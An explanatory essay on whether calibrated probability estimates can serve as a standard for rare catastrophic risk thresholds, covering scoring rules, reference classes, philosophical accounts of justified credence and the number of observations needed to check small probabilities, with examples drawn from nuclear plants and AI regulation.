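# Calibrated credence as a standard for rare catastrophic risks

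## What calibration means and why it is proposed as a risk standard

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events then happen. A meteorologist is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for the other percentages. Weather services have long judged their forecasters this way because they can check each forecast the next day. Calibration is also appealing as a standard for regulating dangerous activities. A rule that caps the probability of a catastrophe needs someone to estimate that probability, and it seems reasonable to require a good record from whoever does. But the catastrophes that such rules address are very rare, and some have never happened.

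### One hundred rain forecasts

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain reports a credence of 0.3. Checking credences against outcomes requires counting cases in a reference class, which is the set of cases treated as similar to the one in question. For rain tomorrow, the class might be all days at one weather station, all April days there, or all April days that follow a drop in air pressure. The base rate is the frequency of rain in the chosen class, before any adjustment for the details of the particular day.

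The event also needs a precise definition. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses a 40% chance of rain as its example of an ambiguous probability. On one reading, it means that rain fell at some point in the day on about 40% of past days with similar conditions. In the invented record below, a day likewise counts as rainy if any rain fell that day at one station.

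| Stated probability of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 40% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| All forecasts | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The forecaster is calibrated at 10% and 80% but overstates the chance of rain at 40%. Plotting the last column against the first gives what the statistician Dawid calls the empirical calibration curve in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve lies on the diagonal.

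Discrimination is a separate skill, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. This forecaster discriminates fairly well, with an average forecast of 56% before wet days and 23% before dry ones. Someone who said 55% before every wet day and 45% before every dry day would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

### Scoring the record

Two formulas turn such a record into a single number. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, where oᵢ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not:

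Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The log score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Log score = −(1/N) Σ [oᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − oᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for both. The record in the table earns a Brier score of 0.143 and a log score of 0.452.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster whose credence is q but who reports p expects a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest only when p = q.

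The two rules differ in how they score forecasts in the tail, the range of very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 1 in 10,000, another gives it 1 in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.9998 and 0.999998, while their log scores are 9.2 and 13.8. If the event does not happen, both rules give both forecasters a score close to zero.

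The Brier score also splits into parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability, and let nₖ be the number of days in group k, pₖ the probability stated for them, fₖ the frequency of rain among them, and f the base rate over all N days. Then:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

Statisticians call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Only the 40% row contributes to it here, giving 30 × 0.1² / 100 = 0.003. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from the base rate, and comes to (50 × 0.2² + 30 × 0² + 20 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.07. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.003 − 0.07 + 0.21 = 0.143.

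*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) uses an older two-part version that combines resolution and uncertainty into one quantity, refinement, which here is 0.21 − 0.07 = 0.14. Refinement is the lowest score that relabelling the groups can achieve. If the forecaster had relabelled the thirty 40% days as 30% days, the score would have dropped from 0.143 to 0.14. To score lower than that, the forecaster would have to sort the days into better groups, which requires knowledge of the weather.

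A forecaster who says 30% every day has only one group of forecasts, and it rains on 30% of those days, so reliability is zero, which is a perfect score. Resolution is also zero, so the Brier score is 0.21. Judged by calibration alone, this forecaster beats the one in the table, yet the forecast never helps anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Dawid uses such a forecaster to explain why calibration is not enough to make forecasts good, and describes calibration as a property that people have often taken as a minimum. A theorem that Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1998 is more unsettling. It shows that a procedure can, without using any meteorology, generate forecasts that are sure to become calibrated in the long run, whatever the outcomes turn out to be.

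### A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year

A rule might allow a hazardous activity, such as running a reactor or a laboratory that stores lethal viruses, only if its yearly probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a limit set directly on estimated risk a risk threshold. It cites a British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and an American aviation limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

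The American nuclear regulator has used the figure in the example as a benchmark but declined to make it a condition for permission to operate. Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts the history in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). In 1983 the Commission adopted a design objective that the likelihood of a large-scale core melt should normally be below 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. It left that objective out of its final policy statement in 1986, then brought the number back in 1990 as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging its own regulations. In the same decision, it held that risk calculations were still too uncertain for numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements. A core melt does not necessarily cause a public catastrophe, since the containment building may hold. For a large release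 of radioactive material, the 1986 statement proposed a guideline a hundred times stricter, 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

People now discuss such limits for artificial intelligence, though few have written any down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, found none that expressed its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. xAI, for instance, named a severity (more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack) but did not combine it with a probability. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating either.

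### Whose probability?

The rule doesn't specify whose probability must be below 1 in 10,000. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a helpful distinction between acts that are wrong relative to the facts, to the person's beliefs, and to the evidence. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, illustrates it with an adult who lets a baby keep a piece of candy, unaware that it is poisoned. The adult acts wrongly relative to the facts but not relative to their own beliefs. If the adult saw a warning on the candy that it was poisonous to infants but didn't draw the conclusion, the act is also wrong relative to the evidence. Philosophers can dispute whether these are three senses of one word or one sense applied to different bodies of information, but the drafter of a threshold still has to choose among them.

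"Risk" has the same three readings. Suppose a plant's operator sincerely puts the yearly probability of catastrophe at 1 in 50,000, but the maintenance logs, which the operator has not studied, support a figure of 1 in 2,000. Suppose also that a backup valve is sturdier than anyone has reason to think, so that the objective chance, the plant's actual tendency to fail, is 1 in 20,000. The plant then meets the rule if "risk" means the operator's belief or the objective chance, but not if it means the probability the evidence supports.

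If the rule depends only on what an operator believes, an operator who wants to proceed can comply by being optimistic. Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, describes the subjective account of probability as requiring only that a person's degrees of belief obey the axioms of the probability calculus. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds may create an incentive for artificially low estimates. Gasiola and colleagues call the corresponding danger under the AI Act "risk hacking". The Act lets providers of some systems argue their way out of the high-risk category, and a provider who also chooses the method of calculation can choose one that gives a low estimate.

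Kyburg argues that what a body of evidence makes probable is as objective as what a set of premises implies, and doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. In the simplest version of his theory, the probability of an event is its frequency in the narrowest reference class for which statistics exist. Where the statistics are only approximate, the result is an interval, which in the worst case runs from 0 to 1. A regulator facing a catastrophe without precedent is close to that worst case. An interval from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 contains the threshold, so the rule yields no decision.

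The plant's neighbours presumably care about the objective chance of a catastrophe, but no one can determine it by inspecting the plant. The Commission's 1986 statement attributed several of the large uncertainties in reactor risk to a lack of experience with severe accidents. If the world is deterministic, the chance of a catastrophe this year is already either 0 or 1, so the rule forbids exactly those activities that will end badly, which is of no use to an inspector. Some philosophers conclude that objective risk does not exist and that every risk is relative to somebody's information.

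A credence differs from a best guess at the chance. An assessor might be 99% sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 and 1% sure that it is 1 in 100. The best guess is then a tenth of the threshold, but the assessor's credence in a catastrophe is the weighted average, 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1.1 in 10,000, which is above the threshold. The Commission likewise chose to compare mean estimates with its safety objectives, while warning that a mean does not remove the need to understand the uncertainties behind it.

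### Calibrated credence as a middle course

Calibrated credence looks workable compared with these three readings. It is still somebody's belief, so no one has to discover the true chance first, which Dawid counts as an advantage. An earlier proposal defined the "true" probability of rain as its frequency on days identical in all relevant respects, and Dawid doubted that forecasters could agree on which days those were. Checking calibration requires only the forecasts and the outcomes.

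A track record also lets others check an assessor's forecasts. If an assessor's 1% forecasts of pipe failures came true 5% of the time, anyone can see it, and a regulator can discount or reject that assessor's figures. Someone else has to make this check, because an assessor's sincere confidence in their own numbers is no evidence that the numbers are calibrated. Dawid proved that forecasters who update coherently on each day's outcome must assign probability 1 to their own long-run calibration, however bad their record so far.

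Foster and Hart show that calibration also benefits the people who act on forecasts. A market trader, for example, can cover a stall for 35 euros a day, or leave it open and lose 100 euros if it rains, so covering is worthwhile whenever the probability of rain is above 35%. If the trader trusts the forecaster in the table, they cover the stall on the thirty 40% days and spend 1,050 euros. Leaving it open would have cost 900 euros, because it rained on only nine of those days. The extra 150 euros is the trader's regret from acting on a miscalibrated forecast. Foster and Hart prove that this regret, averaged over all the days, is exactly the miscalibration part of the score when the trader's own costs define the scoring rule. A calibrated forecaster reduces it to zero for every user, whatever their costs, as long as their possible losses are bounded. This makes calibration especially useful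 for a regulator who must publish one probability for many parties.

However, Foster and Hart's limit on regret grows in proportion to how much the losses can vary. When the loss from a catastrophe is a million times the loss from taking precautions, miscalibration too slight to notice in a table of rain forecasts can be ruinous.

The standard is harder to apply to catastrophes than to rain for two reasons. First, calibration describes a group of forecasts, such as a row of the table. Rain can follow 80% of the 80% forecasts even if 80% was not a sensible figure for a particular Tuesday. But the permit depends only on the operator's figure of 1 in 50,000 for one plant. Second, catastrophes are so rare that there are few, if any, to check the forecasts against. Suppose an assessor gives each of 100 plants a 1 in 10,000 yearly probability of catastrophe, and the plants fail independently. If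 the assessor is right, there is a 99% chance of a year without a catastrophe. If the true frequency is ten times higher, the chance is still 90%.

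## What a calibrated record says about one estimate

A permit for a hazardous plant depends on a single estimate, whereas calibration is a property of many forecasts. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) traces this difference to two ways of thinking about probability, which he calls "groupist" and "individualist". Groupist theories treat a probability as a property of a collection, such as the proportion of smokers in a country or of heads in an endless series of coin tosses. Individualist theories treat it as a property of a single event, such as the odds at which somebody would bet on the event or a coin's physical tendency to land heads.

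People often treat a group's risk as an individual's without noticing. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure apparently came from the website of a genetic-testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. That figure describes a group, and Dawid asks whether Jolie was right to take it as her own risk. Some events have no obvious group to start from. Barack Obama called the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden "a 55/45 situation" because nobody could be sure that bin Laden was there.

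### From the group to the individual

Applying a group's frequency to one member requires an assumption about the group. On a frequency theory, the members must be alike in every relevant respect, which is plausible for tosses of one coin. A person who thinks of probabilities as betting odds needs only a weaker assumption, that they have no reason to tell the members apart, so the order in which the cases come up doesn't affect their odds. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that such a person must expect the frequency to settle at some value in the long run and, on learning that value, should use it as their probability for each case.

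New information about a case can make the overall rate the wrong probability for it. Dawid imagines a large number of students sitting exams. Someone who knows nothing about them can use the overall failure rate as the probability that one student, Karl, will fail, but not after learning that Karl is unusually bright.

Karl also belongs to more than one group, which raises the reference class problem. One could estimate his chance of failing statistics from his failure rate in other exams or from other students' failure rate in statistics. Either seems reasonable, but the two rates will usually differ, and neither uses all the available information. The same problem arises for a plant, which can be grouped with plants of the same design or with plants run by the same operator.

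Narrowing the class does not solve the problem. To estimate the risk that a man called Sam dies within a year, one can match him with others of his age, sex, smoking habits and so on. But each further detail shrinks the matching group, until it contains only Sam. The frequency also need not converge as the class narrows. *What is justified credence?* (Pettigrew 2018) illustrates this with a fair die. The probability of an even number is 1/2. It drops to 1/3 if we learn that the number is below 4, and returns to 1/2 if we also learn that it is above 1. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This gives a stopping point, but where it falls depends on which statistics somebody happened to collect.

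Using different classes for different questions can also lead to contradictions. In *Calibration*, van Fraassen (1983) imagines someone in Toronto in December who has to give the chances of precipitation and of snow. For precipitation they consult an almanac, which records it on about one day in five. For snow they look out at a cold, overcast sky and say 1/3. Each figure may be right for its class, but snow is a form of precipitation, so it cannot be more probable than precipitation.

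### Four tests of a forecaster

Dawid therefore also works in the opposite direction. He starts with a probability for each individual case, however the forecaster arrived at it, and compares these probabilities with what happened. He describes four increasingly strict versions of this comparison.

Overall calibration compares the average forecast with the frequency of the event over all cases. Probability calibration, the usual meaning of "calibration", makes this comparison separately for each stated probability. If wet and dry days strictly alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain passes both tests. The same forecaster fails a test of subset calibration, which makes the comparison within a group of cases picked without using any information about them. If the tester picks every second day, for instance, it will have rained on all of those days or on none.

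Information-based calibration lets the tester choose which forecasts to check using anything the forecaster knew at the time, but nothing else. For example, the tester might select the Tuesdays that followed two wet days. A forecaster who makes full use of the information should be calibrated on every such selection. Computer scientists have since turned this idea into algorithms that calibrate forecasts for many subgroups at once.

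Suppose that 500 of 100,000 plants have a faulty design, and each of these has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. Each of the other 99,500 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. One forecaster knows only the pooled failure rate, and another knows each plant's design.

| Forecaster | Plants | Stated yearly probability | Expected failures | Against a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the pooled rate | All 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 6 | Below |
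| Knows the designs | 500 faulty | 1 in 100 | 5 | Above |
| Knows the designs | 99,500 sound | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | Below |

Apart from chance yearly variation, both forecasters are calibrated at every probability they state. They also pass subset calibration if the faulty plants are scattered at random through the register. Yet a faulty plant would get a permit under the pooled figure but not under the other forecaster's figure, which is about 170 times higher.

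Information-based calibration distinguishes the forecasters only if the tester knows the designs. That tester can select the 500 faulty plants and find about five failures a year among them, where the pooled forecast implied 0.03. A tester who knows no more than the pooled forecaster cannot select those plants, so the pooled figure is faultless relative to that information.

The Brier score barely distinguishes the two forecasters. Its expected value is 0.0000599 for the pooled forecaster and 0.0000594 for the informed one, an improvement of less than 1%. The expected log score improves by 37%, from 0.00064 to 0.00040.

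Even a calibrated forecast based on the design can misstate the risk at individual plants. Suppose the fault is dangerous only on soft ground, where 50 of the faulty plants stand and fail with probability 1 in 10, while the 450 on rock never fail. A forecast of 1 in 100 is still calibrated for the faulty plants as a group. But someone who also knew the ground would permit the 450 plants that someone who knew only the design would reject.

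Dawid concludes that this kind of individual risk is always relative to a body of information. Estimates based on more information vary around the estimate based on less, and average out to it. Here, 0.5% of plants at 1 in 100 and 99.5% at 1 in 100,000 average to the pooled figure of 6 in 100,000. Even in a deterministic world, probabilities between 0 and 1 remain legitimate for people who lack the information that would settle the outcome. Dawid thinks people should use more detailed information when they have it.

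The strictest test requires forecasters to be calibrated on every selection of cases that their information allows. If two forecasters share the same information and both pass, their forecasts for individual cases must eventually agree. This result comes closer than any other to fixing individual probabilities from frequencies, but the agreement holds only in the limit. A forecaster could change the figures for any finite number of cases and still pass, so the test does not determine the figure for any particular plant. Dawid also notes that no system for turning past data into definite probabilities is sure to pass.

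### What forecasters expect of themselves

Dawid proved in 1982 that coherent forecasters expect to satisfy information-based calibration, so they cannot object to it as an arbitrary demand. The forecaster's surprise on day k is eₖ − pₖ, where eₖ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and pₖ is the forecaster's own probability of rain given everything known beforehand. The expected surprise is therefore zero. Earlier surprises are part of what the forecaster already knows, so they cannot help to predict the next one, and surprises on different days are uncorrelated under the forecaster's own probabilities. Each has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average surprise over N days has a variance of at most 1/(4N). After 10,000 days its standard deviation is at most 0.005. The forecaster assigns probability 1 to the average surprise converging to zero as N grows. The same argument covers any selection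 of days that uses only the information available beforehand.

In the 2018 paper, Dawid uses the theorem as a sanity check. If the forecasts turn out to be miscalibrated, something has happened that the forecaster was certain would not, and this discredits the whole set. The 1982 paper emphasizes the theorem's "destructive implications for the theory of coherence", since no bad record can shake the forecaster's certainty. *The calibration question* proposes that a subjectivist may attribute particular bad experiences to luck, but must balance this against a sense that their own knowledge is inadequate. When failures are rare, an operator can call a single accident bad luck under almost any estimate.

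### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra's theorem of 1998 raises the worry that a forecaster may earn a good record without deserving it. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) present the problem as a game between a forecaster and an opponent who controls the weather. A forecaster who announces a definite probability each day loses, because the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is 50% or lower and keep it dry otherwise. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing at random among several forecasts. The opponent may know the odds of each choice but has to set the weather before seeing the forecast.

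A strategy that Foster published in 1999 shows how this works. The forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins, uses only their midpoints (5%, 15%, ..., 95%) as forecasts, and tracks how often it has rained after each one. If some midpoint has never been used, or the frequency of rain after it lies inside its bin, the forecaster announces that midpoint. If no midpoint qualifies, it must have rained too often after forecasts of 5%, because a frequency cannot fall below 0, and too seldom after forecasts of 95%, because a frequency cannot exceed 1. There must then be two neighbouring midpoints with too much rain after the lower one and too little after the higher one, and the forecaster picks one of these two at random. Rain improves the record if the pick was the higher one, and a dry day improves it if the pick was the lower one, so the opponent cannot reliably worsen the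 record.

Gupta and Ramdas avoid randomness by letting the forecaster announce two neighbouring probabilities, as in "35% to 45%", and counting whichever is closer to the outcome. With ten bins, the calibration error after T days is at most 0.05 + 10/T for any sequence of weather, which is 0.06 after 1,000 days.

A forecaster can follow either procedure without a barometer. Both are too coarse to matter for a probability of 1 in 10,000, since with ten bins every probability below 10% counts as the same forecast. But the principle is general, and other researchers have extended it to stricter tests, including some in which a checking rule selects the days. A calibrated record is therefore good evidence of knowledge only when combined with some account of how the forecaster produced it.

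### Calibration as the aim of a probability judgment

Van Fraassen gives calibration a more basic role. A belief is correct if it is true, but an 80% forecast of rain is neither correct nor incorrect on a day that stays dry. He distinguishes whether an attitude is reasonable from whether events vindicate it. A decision to see a play is reasonable if the reviews are good, and a good performance vindicates it. He proposes that, for probabilities, vindication is calibration. In support, he proves that forecasters will be perfectly calibrated if they put every day in the right reference class, know how often it rains in each class, and face a representative set of days.

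He argues that a set of judgments is at least unreasonable if nothing could vindicate it. To test someone's probabilities for today, we imagine as many more days as we like to which they would give the same probabilities, and we choose the weather on those days freely. The person is potentially calibrated if some choice brings the frequencies as close as we like to the stated probabilities.

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that it will rain all day, a 30% chance that it will stay dry all day, and a 60% chance that one or the other will happen. In any collection of days, the frequency of "one or the other" is the sum of the two separate frequencies. The first two figures add up to 50% rather than 60%, so at least one of the three must be wrong by more than 3 percentage points. Van Fraassen proves that probabilities are potentially calibrated exactly when they obey the probability calculus.

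This is an elegant defence of those rules, but it gives no way to tell a good risk estimate from a bad one. An operator who puts the yearly probability of catastrophe at 1 in a million passes, since one can imagine a million similar plants with one catastrophe among them, but so does an operator who says 1 in 100 about the same plant. Van Fraassen accepts this latitude. He holds that "rationality is only bridled irrationality", and so declines to give rules for choosing reference classes.

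The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld attacked calibration as an aim in 1985, and Pettigrew endorses the objection that it is too easy to achieve. People who assign a probability to every claim they consider and to its negation can be perfectly calibrated by giving everything 50%, since exactly half of the claims are true. By the same standard, someone who gives 99% to a truth and 1% to its negation does worse than someone who gives 50% to both.

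Van Fraassen's definition blocks this trick because he groups forecasts by the kind of event as well as by the number. He would compare a 50% forecast of plant failure with the frequency of plant failures, and the forecast would be far off. But a forecaster who gives every plant the pooled failure rate still counts as calibrated. Seidenfeld and others pointed out that a perfectly calibrated forecaster need not be informative, and grouping forecasts by kind of event does not answer that objection.

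### Judging the process behind a credence

Frank Ramsey suggested judging an opinion by the habit that produced it, and judging the habit by how closely its degrees of belief match the proportion of those beliefs that are true. Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, develops this into an account of reliable processes. He compares it with the rival view that a process is reliable if its credences are close to the truth, as measured by the Brier score.

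His example is a birdwatcher who glimpses colours in trees. A blue patch is a blue jay 95% of the time, because few other things in trees are blue. A red patch is a cardinal only 70% of the time, because berries are red too. The table splits each Brier score into miscalibration and refinement, which is the part that changing the stated probability cannot remove.

| Process | Credence | Frequency | Miscalibration | Refinement | Brier score |
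|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue patch, so blue jay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Red patch, so cardinal | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Blue patch, so blue jay, but underconfident | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.1225 | 0.0475 | 0.17 |

The underconfident process gets a better Brier score than the cardinal process, although its credence is 35 percentage points too low. Dunn finds this absurd. Given only a red patch, 0.7 is the best credence to have in a cardinal, whereas anyone could improve the underconfident process by raising its credence. He concludes that reliability is calibration, and that the Brier score favours processes that deal with easy questions.

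Questions about rare catastrophes are easy in this sense. An assessor who puts plants' yearly probability of failure at 1 in a million when it is actually 1 in 10,000 underestimates the risk a hundredfold, but still earns an expected Brier score of about 0.0001, far better than a competent weather forecaster's.

Since a process can match the frequencies by luck, Dunn also counts the credences it would produce in nearby possible situations. He imagines a professor who each day lies to the odd-numbered students who ask him a question and tells the truth to the even-numbered ones. Jane has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor, so all her resulting beliefs are true. But her method isn't reliable, because she could easily have come at another time and been lied to. In the nearby situations, Dunn lets chance circumstances vary and holds lasting regularities fixed, and he admits that the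 distinction is vague. It is hardest to apply to a plant with a short, clean record, where the question is whether the plant has avoided accidents by luck.

Dunn also discusses a close parallel to the plants. Of 100 patients with a swollen finger, 70 have a fracture. One process uses only the swelling and gives every patient a 0.7 probability of a fracture. Another also uses pain, and gives 0.9 to the 50 patients in severe pain, 45 of whom have a fracture, and 0.5 to the other 50, 25 of whom do. If these rates are stable, both processes are perfectly calibrated and so perfectly reliable by his definition, though any doctor would prefer the one that uses pain. Dunn replies that reliability is only one virtue of a process. The process that uses pain has better refinement, 0.17 against 0.21, and a doctor who has both should rely on it because it uses all the other's evidence and more.

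In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang builds that last requirement into the definition. Someone who knows that it rains on 20% of days and says 20% for Wednesday has a calibrated method, but their 20% is not justified if they ignore strong evidence that Wednesday will be wet. Tang judges a credence by its ground, meaning the evidence on which the person bases it. The credence must be close to the objective probability of the claim given that ground, and the person must not have fuller evidence that supports a different figure. Someone who is confident that they see an elephant, but overlooks a memory of taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants, fails the second condition.

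On this account, an operator who has the design records of a faulty plant and ignores them is not justified in using the pooled figure, while an operator who never asked for the records is justified. That may be a fair assessment of the operator's reasoning, but a regulator who adopted it would give operators a reason not to ask for the records.

Pettigrew argues that the accounts of Dunn and Tang, with some repairs, count exactly the same credences as justified. One repair is to describe a process narrowly, as forming a particular credence in a particular claim on a particular ground. Such a process is calibrated if the credence equals the frequency with which the claim is true in nearby cases where the person has that ground, and this frequency is roughly what Tang means by objective probability. Pettigrew objects that neither account explains why this match is valuable. A credence could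 match many other quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same evidence who share it, and nobody would value that. He argues that calibration is valuable because it goes with expected accuracy. If the objective probability of the claim given the ground is p, then a credence of p has the best expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule.

Someone still has to say which process produced a given credence. Tang imagines a girl, Ida, who hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and becomes 90% confident of it. Her method might be to trust any human being, any teacher, this teacher on the subject of Darwin, or this teacher when speaking in a low voice, and each method could have a different success rate. This is the reference class problem again, applied to methods of judgment. Tang borrows a partial solution from the philosopher William Alston, who identifies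 the method by the psychological mechanism that produced the credence. If the pitch of the teacher's voice doesn't affect Ida's confidence, it isn't part of her method.

It is much harder to identify the process behind a figure that a team of engineers reached over two years with several models and a lot of argument. The process might be risk analysis in general, this team's analyses, or this team's analyses of designs that nobody has yet operated. These three processes could have very different records, and the last may have none.

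### Imagined repetitions

Where there is no record, one response is to imagine one, as Tang does. An estimate is hypothetically calibrated if it equals the frequency of the event over many imagined repetitions of the case. In a world with a single coin that someone tosses only once, the actual frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, yet the coin's symmetry seems to justify a credence of 0.5. Imagining many tosses of similar coins provides a frequency to compare with that credence.

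The coin is an easy case because it is clear what to repeat. For a plant whose design nobody has checked, the frequency of failure depends on what each repetition holds fixed. If each repetition draws a new plant from the register, the frequency is 6 in 100,000. If each repetition keeps the same design, the frequency is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, depending on the design. If each repetition keeps everything the same, including every crack in the pipes, then in a deterministic world the plant fails every time or never.

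The frequency also depends on whether the imagined repetitions follow one another or start afresh. Dawid describes an urn that contains one red and one green ball. After each draw, the ball goes back in along with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely on the next draw. The proportion of red draws settles in the long run at a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Continuing a single series might therefore give a frequency of 0.2 or 0.9 for red, while starting again with the original two balls before each draw gives red half the time. The same ambiguity arises for a plant where each incident damages equipment and makes another incident more likely.

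Even if everyone agreed on what to repeat, nobody could observe the repetitions. Dawid calls the idea of rerunning the entire history of the Earth's weather "closer to science fiction than to real science". He accepts that a picture of many possible futures, some red and some green, can help people grasp a probability they already have. A computer simulation cannot replace those observations. If its programmer sets the chance of a valve failure at 1 in 1,000, the valve will fail in about one run in 1,000, however real valves behave. Simulations can show what a set of assumptions implies for a complicated plant, but if an estimate agrees with a simulation built on the same assumptions, that confirms only the calculation.

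Some events, such as Tang's examples of the Big Bang and Darwin's birth in 1809, are hard to repeat even in imagination. For these, he proposes counting other claims that the person came to believe in the same way and with equal confidence, such as other things Ida's teacher said about Darwin. An advantage is that some of those claims are real and people can check them. For a catastrophe, this means looking at the assessor's estimates of other things. Whether skill at those estimates carries over to catastrophes is an empirical question.

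Dawid argues similarly about Cain, a prisoner who is up for parole. If a forecaster's probabilities have passed a suitable set of tests, other people can have "some limited confidence" in the forecaster's figure for Cain. But forecasts are harder to calibrate when they draw on more detailed information. Dawid therefore sees a case for using only a few characteristics, which a law could specify, even though the estimates would be less penetrating. A regulator could likewise specify that estimates use only a plant's design, age and ground. The resulting figures would be easier to check, but they would leave out whatever is peculiar to one plant, and an unprecedented catastrophe may well depend on such a peculiarity.

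## How many outcomes it takes to check a small probability

Even if a regulator accepts such simplified estimates and treats all plants of the same design, age and type of ground as comparable, checking a small probability takes a great many years of operation.

### The rule of three

If every plant has the same yearly probability p of a catastrophe, and the years are independent, then the probability of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is evidence against high values of p because they would make it unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out the values that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining value satisfies

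(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's probability is about 3/n. For a 99% bound, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year takes about 30,000 comparable years without a catastrophe. A hundred plants would take three centuries to accumulate that record. A single catastrophe in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 years, because the upper bound on the annual probability after one event is 4.7/n, where n is the number of years observed. A limit of 1 in 1,000,000 takes three million years without a catastrophe.

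Even safe plants can fail this test. If the true annual probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, there is a 26% chance of at least one in 30,000 years.

Pooling the years of many plants also requires the plants to be alike and to fail independently. If a hundred plants run the same faulty control program, a hundred plant-years may give little more evidence than one trial. In the earlier register of 100,000 plants, only 0.5% had the faulty design. A random sample of 30,000 plant-years from that register would include about 150 from faulty plants. If none of those 150 had a failure, the 95% upper bound on the faulty design's failure rate would still be 2% a year.

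### One quiet year and one catastrophe

Suppose one assessor puts a plant's yearly probability of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000,000. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one estimate over the other. It is the probability of the observation under one estimate divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose one estimate puts the probability of a catastrophe in a given year at 0.000001 and another puts it at 0.01. A year without a catastrophe is about 1.01 times as likely under the lower estimate (0.999999 against 0.99), so someone who started out thinking the two equally likely to be right would now give the lower one 50.25%. A year with a catastrophe is 10,000 times as likely under the higher estimate and would instead make the same person 99.99% sure of the higher one. It would take about 917 years without a catastrophe to shift the odds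 as far towards the lower estimate.

The contrast is sharper if the higher estimate is 1 in 10,000. One catastrophe then shifts the odds toward that estimate by a factor of 100, and it takes about 46,500 years without a catastrophe to shift them back. Nearly all the evidence that could quickly settle such a disagreement would come from the event the regulator wants to prevent.

### Telling two forecasters apart

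Assessors who make many forecasts have longer records to check. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that even a long record would not be enough to identify a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports less than 1%, so F is the better forecaster. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score under the log score, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier score.

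The forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly on those. If G's floor is ε, the expected gap between their average scores is about ε²/4 for the log score and ε³/3 for the Brier score. With a floor of 1%, these are 0.000025 and 0.00000033. Each forecaster's score varies far more than this from one event to the next, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1. The average of N scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N), which must be much smaller than the gap to tell the forecasters apart. The required N therefore grows as 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

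These are order-of-magnitude estimates that omit constant factors. The exact variances, 1/4 for the log score and 7/180 for the Brier score, raise the requirements to about 2 billion and 2 trillion forecasts, respectively.

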